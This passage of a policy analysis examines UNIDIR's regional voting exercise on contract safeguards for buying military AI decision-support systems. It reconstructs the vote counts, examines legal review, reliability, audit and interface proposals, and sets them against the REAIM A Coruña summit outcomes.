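| 9. Disclosure of vulnerabilities | 6.2 | 20.0 | 13.2 | 3.2 | 14.8 |
| 10. Supplier backdoor | 1.6 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100.1 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 93.4 | 99.9 |

The column for Europe and North America adds up to only 93.4 per cent. The other four columns add up to 100 per cent, allowing for rounding, and so do all ten columns for the other two capabilities. About two votes are probably missing from the table.

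Afina does not give the number of votes, but it can be estimated from the percentages because each share must represent a whole number of votes. In the column for Latin America and the Caribbean, the smallest share above zero is 3.7 per cent, which is one vote out of 27, and all the other shares are multiples of it. The other columns fit totals of 31 votes for Europe and North America (29 of them in the table), 68 for West Asia and the Middle East, 95 for Asia-Pacific and 129 for Africa. If everyone cast three votes, those totals correspond to about 9, 10, 23, 32 and 43 people. Totals twice as large would also fit, but only if every measure had received an even number of votes in the region, which is unlikely.

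One vote changes a measure's share by 3.7 percentage points in the smallest group and by 0.8 points in the largest. In Europe and North America, digital forensics came first with six votes, and four other measures got five each. In Asia-Pacific, disclosure of vulnerabilities beat consistent reliability by 19 votes to 18. Neither lead is strong evidence of what the region prefers, and Afina warns against treating the votes as regional positions.

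### What the votes support

Legal review was the only popular measure with steady support across regions, at 16.1 to 18.5 per cent of votes. Support for the supplier backdoor was just as steady, but close to zero. Each participant had three votes, so about half of the participants in every region chose legal review. Some explained that an AI-DSS affects how forces apply international humanitarian law and can directly affect civilians. Those who did not choose legal review may still have thought the law important. Several participants said that compliance is obligatory however short the deadline, and a person who takes legal review for granted may use all three votes on other measures.

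Support for making the supplier responsible for reliability varied much more. The measure received 20.9 per cent of the votes in Africa, compared with 7.4 per cent in Latin America and the Caribbean and the same share in West Asia and the Middle East. About 27 of 43 people chose it in Nairobi and 5 of 23 in Islamabad. Groups of these sizes would seldom differ so much by chance if their members had voted independently, but the participants had already discussed the measures with one another.

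Participants in Islamabad did value reliability in other systems, giving the same measure 22.7 per cent of their votes for the drone swarm and 16.7 per cent for electronic warfare. Perhaps they thought that a commander would catch a decision-support system's mistakes, whereas nobody checks the output of a drone's navigation software before the drone acts on it. If so, they were relying on human review, and the experiments with users cast doubt on how well people do it. Or they may have wanted legal review and forensics more and run out of votes.

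Afina writes that legal reviews, access to pre-deployment information and consistent reliability attracted consistently high shares across regions. This is true of legal reviews. Reliability did well in three regions, but in two it received less than the 10 per cent expected from random voting. Pre-deployment information did well in four regions but received only 3.2 per cent, or one vote, in Europe and North America. If both missing votes belong to that measure, its support there rises from one of about ten people to three, and its share to 9.7 per cent. The low figure is therefore weak evidence that Europeans and North Americans don't want the information.

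The combined totals for all regions are closer to Afina's description. Legal reviews received about 61 votes, reliability 57 and pre-deployment information 50, while no other measure received more than 41. But Africa and Asia-Pacific cast 224 of the roughly 350 votes, so the totals mostly reflect those two regions. If each region has equal weight, digital forensics ranks narrowly above pre-deployment information, though the missing votes could reverse that order too.

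The same reconstruction allows a comparison with the other two purchases. These are approximate shares of all votes, with the five regions combined.

| Measure | Electronic warfare | Drone swarm | Decision support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal reviews | 13% | 11% | 17% |
| Digital forensics | 9% | 7% | 11% |
| Performance reviews | 15% | 17% | 12% |
| Pre-deployment information | 16% | 16% | 14% |
| Consistent reliability | 17% | 22% | 16% |

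Afina concludes that participants emphasised reviews and information most strongly for decision support. The votes support this for legal reviews and forensics. The difference was greatest in Islamabad, where legal reviews received 3.0 per cent of votes for electronic warfare and 17.6 per cent for the AI-DSS. But performance reviews and pre-deployment information received slightly smaller shares for decision support than for the other two capabilities.

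Putting legal reviews ahead of performance reviews creates a practical problem because the legal review depends on performance results. To decide whether staff may rely on a list of nominations, a lawyer needs to know how many of them are wrong, and in which conditions. If a state funded only the legal review, the lawyer would have to assess the system without any error rate measured since its sale.

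### Explanations were not on the list

None of the ten measures would have required the system to give reasons for a particular recommendation. Pre-deployment information is a form of transparency that lets the buyer see how the supplier built and tested the system. Digital forensics, which requires traceability, helps investigators reconstruct an incident. These two measures together received about a quarter of the votes on decision support, but neither would help a commander who must quickly decide whether a warehouse is an ammunition store.

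The votes therefore can't show whether participants valued explanations more or less than legal review. UNIDIR did not claim the list was complete. It chose measures to represent principles such as compliance with the law, transparency, accountability and traceability. But the Seoul summit had already called for personnel to be able to understand and explain the outputs of military AI, so explainability was an obvious candidate for the list.

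Some participants did consider opacity when they voted. Those who favoured forensics argued that prevention is not enough, because an opaque system makes it harder to establish who is accountable unless good records exist. They treated the opacity as permanent and asked for a way to investigate its consequences. An eleventh measure could have required the supplier to show which inputs led to each recommendation, and to prove it by rerunning the system without those inputs. Participants would then have had to decide whether this measure was worth giving up a legal review or a promise of reliability.

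### Contract terms that conflict

UNIDIR deliberately included measures that are difficult to combine. For example, a buyer who takes over all maintenance can retrain the model, but the supplier can hardly guarantee the reliability of a model that someone else has retrained. In Africa, out of roughly 43 people, about 19 voted for control of maintenance and about 27 for supplier responsibility for reliability, so at least a few must have chosen both. Both measures can work together if the supplier guarantees only the version it delivered and the buyer takes responsibility for later ones.

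Many participants who wanted complete control of maintenance also said that their states lacked the people and technical skills for it. Without those skills, a state could have the right to repair a system but be unable to do so. A contract could phase the handover, with the supplier training local engineers and giving up its role only when they have repaired a set number of faults by themselves. The handover would take longer than two months, but arranging the contract would not.

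Regional circumstances explain part of the demand for control. In Islamabad, participants said government agencies carry out much of the region's research and development. They wanted the state to keep authority over the system and its data, and they feared outside interference, especially with systems used near sensitive borders. Control of maintenance received the same 14.7 per cent in Africa, but Afina does not explain this separately. Dependence on foreign suppliers is a plausible reason, since most of the states consulted expected to buy AI abroad and participants at the round tables wanted to rely less on foreign support.

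Outside audits can supply expertise that a state lacks and make the public more willing to trust the result, but they give the auditor access to secret information. About half of the participants who voted in Europe and North America chose an outside audit of the AI-DSS, compared with one person in Asia-Pacific. Afina suggests that this is because Europeans and North Americans are used to partnerships between government and business. Participants proposed vetting the auditors, giving the audit to another government body or a parliamentary one, or finding technical ways to protect the secrets.

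These solutions differ in how independent the auditor would be. A vetted company may hope for more work from the ministry, and another agency answers to the same government. A parliamentary body has more reason to publish bad news but usually employs fewer engineers. A state could have cleared engineers measure the error rates and a parliamentary committee check that the ministry acted on the results.

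The supplier backdoor received about three of the 350 votes. The low support is understandable, because a supplier that can monitor a system during a war can learn about operations, and an enemy may find the backdoor too. But two measures that received more votes depend on information that a backdoor would provide. A supplier can't keep a system reliable in conditions it doesn't know about, and it can disclose only the vulnerabilities it discovers. The buyer could instead send the supplier selected error records with the locations removed. This would let the buyer control what information leaves the country, but the buyer would have to notice the errors first.

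### Harm from a system that worked as intended

The second part of the exercise covered the period after the purchase. Participants reviewed the use of an AI system that had initially worked as intended, then considered unintended consequences, both as a side effect of its use and after a malfunction. The Geneva consultation ran out of time for this part, so participants from the region that gave forensics its highest share did not discuss an investigation.

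A system can meet every requirement and still cause harm if the requirements leave something out. Suppose an AI-DSS must identify vehicles and recommend weapons to destroy them. It correctly identifies a fuel lorry and recommends a suitable missile, but the burning fuel spreads to a nearby clinic. Testers would record a success because nobody had required the software to consider what was near the target. Retraining the model would not help until somebody changed the requirements.

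Participants worried most consistently about automation bias, especially when time is short. They wanted training before deployment and a record of whatever influenced the decision. They also listed legal questions for the review: whether the decision-makers had considered international law, what status the people and objects had, whether the operation was militarily necessary, and whether the rules of engagement were lawful. Most of these questions concern people's decisions rather than the software, and an investigator could not answer them from a model's log alone.

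The proposed response to an incident would start with suspending the system. A designated unit would then retrace the decisions and legal assessments, look for the source of any malfunction and check whether an enemy had interfered. Suspension protects civilians from a repeated fault, but in an escalating conflict it also removes a tool that staff may no longer be able to work without. A force that intends to suspend its AI-DSS after a serious incident needs to practise working without it beforehand.

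Participants pointed out that ordinary weapons malfunction too. A missile, for example, may not fly as planned. They found it harder to say which failures of an AI system are predictable and who should have predicted them. If a state knows how often a system raises false alarms, it has less excuse for not checking the alerts than for not foreseeing a new kind of error.

Supplier liability depends on the contract, so participants wanted contracts to specify in advance who investigates and who pays compensation. They thought this especially important for buyers in the Global South, who might otherwise have no effective legal means of pursuing a foreign supplier. A buyer's complete control of maintenance could make such a claim harder. If the model failed after the buyer retrained it, the supplier would blame the retraining, and the buyer would need a working copy of the original version to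 prove otherwise.

Participants also asked again how to define "reliability", although many had just voted to make the supplier responsible for it. Without a definition, the buyer and the supplier can disagree about whether the supplier has broken its promise. A usable contract clause could require the system to find 90 per cent of vehicles in daylight and flag no more than 1 per cent of other objects as vehicles, with performance measured every three months.

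Participants also suggested several technical safeguards, including an off switch and zones around protected sites where the system may not operate. Such a zone would stop the software from recommending an attack on a hospital even if the model mistook it for a barracks. The zones cover only sites that someone has marked as protected, so they would not have protected the school in Minab if the list still showed it as a Revolutionary Guard building.

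### What the commander's screen should show

The most detailed proposals concerned the display. Participants wanted an AI-DSS to show estimates of collateral damage and the presence of civilians on the same screen the commander uses to decide, and wanted international humanitarian law to determine which information counts as critical. A commander who has to open a second program to check for civilians nearby may skip that step when time is short.

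A display of civilian presence is useful only if it distinguishes areas where no civilians were seen from areas that nobody checked. An empty field could mean that a drone watched the street for six hours or that the database had no entry, so the screen should give the source and time of the last observation. In the Minab strike, a warning that the newest image was seven years old might have been more useful than an estimate of civilian presence based on that image.

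Participants also wanted definitions of the terms on the screen. Their example was "success rate", which the supplier would have to define, along with the types of data behind it. Suppose a screen gives a 90 per cent success rate for a strike on a house. If this is the chance that the missile will hit the house, and there is a 60 per cent chance that the intended person is inside, the chance of both is 54 per cent, assuming the two are independent. Neither figure includes the chance that his children are with him. A commander who takes "success" to mean achieving the aim lawfully will therefore overestimate the chance of doing so.

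For risk assessments, participants wanted the interface to show what information the system had considered, how much weight each item carried and where the data came from. They raised this as a matter of interface design, but it is close to asking for an explanation of each output. As with other attributions, the buyer would have to test whether the weights shown match each item's actual influence on the output.

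Participants made the request after imagining an incident, but they had voted on measures before it. The order may have mattered, because people who have just reviewed a harmful strike are more likely to ask what the commander could see than buyers with a two-month deadline, who think about contracts and delivery. UNIDIR could test this by having half of the groups do the review first and comparing their votes with the others'. It would have to add an explanation measure to the list to see whether support for that measure changes.

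### What followed at A Coruña

UNIDIR (2026) launched the results at the summit in February. The REAIM (2026) programme allotted 70 minutes to the consultations, in two sessions. The first session ran at the same time as a round table on safeguards for reliability and another on explainability and traceability, so delegates who wanted to compare the votes with what engineers know about either subject could attend only one of the three. Davidovic was scheduled to speak elsewhere during the second session, on the end of human judgement in lethal force.

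Several of the participants' proposals also appear in the summit's outcome document, *Pathways to Action*. In it, REAIM (2026) supports audit trails, digital forensics and after-action reviews, and invites industry to deal with interface design problems. REAIM does not ask states to make suppliers responsible for reliability or to demand notice of new vulnerabilities. The provision on legal reviews covers "weapons, means, and methods of warfare" and does not mention repeating the reviews, so it is unclear whether an AI-DSS would get the regular legal review that about half of the voters in each region had chosen.

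It is hard to tell how much the exercises influenced the text, since audit trails and legal reviews were familiar proposals long before 2025. The consultations may have done more to bring governments into the discussion. According to the list in REAIM's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), 45 states had endorsed the document by July, ten more than at the summit. They include Kenya and Pakistan, which each hosted a consultation. But around 30 are European and only four are African, although the Nairobi exercise drew the most voters.

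A government may decline to sign for reasons other than opposition to the measures. Afina reports that many states that had not endorsed the earlier Seoul document kept attending the consultations. Some had no national policy on military AI to compare it with, some had seen the text only at the summit, and others preferred to negotiate at the United Nations. An official from one of these states could still write a reliability clause into the next contract.

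To help with those contracts, UNIDIR and the UN human rights office used the summit to launch a programme on how companies should behave. UNIDIR's *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain* is meant to give companies common guidelines and show governments what responsible procurement should look like. It is still a proposal, and the two offices are looking for contributors. Contributors so far include Microsoft, Hitachi America and the Japan Defense Technology Foundation, but contributing does not commit a company to anything. The finished guidelines will also be voluntary, so a buyer who wants access to test results or notice of new vulnerabilities will still have to put those terms in the contract.
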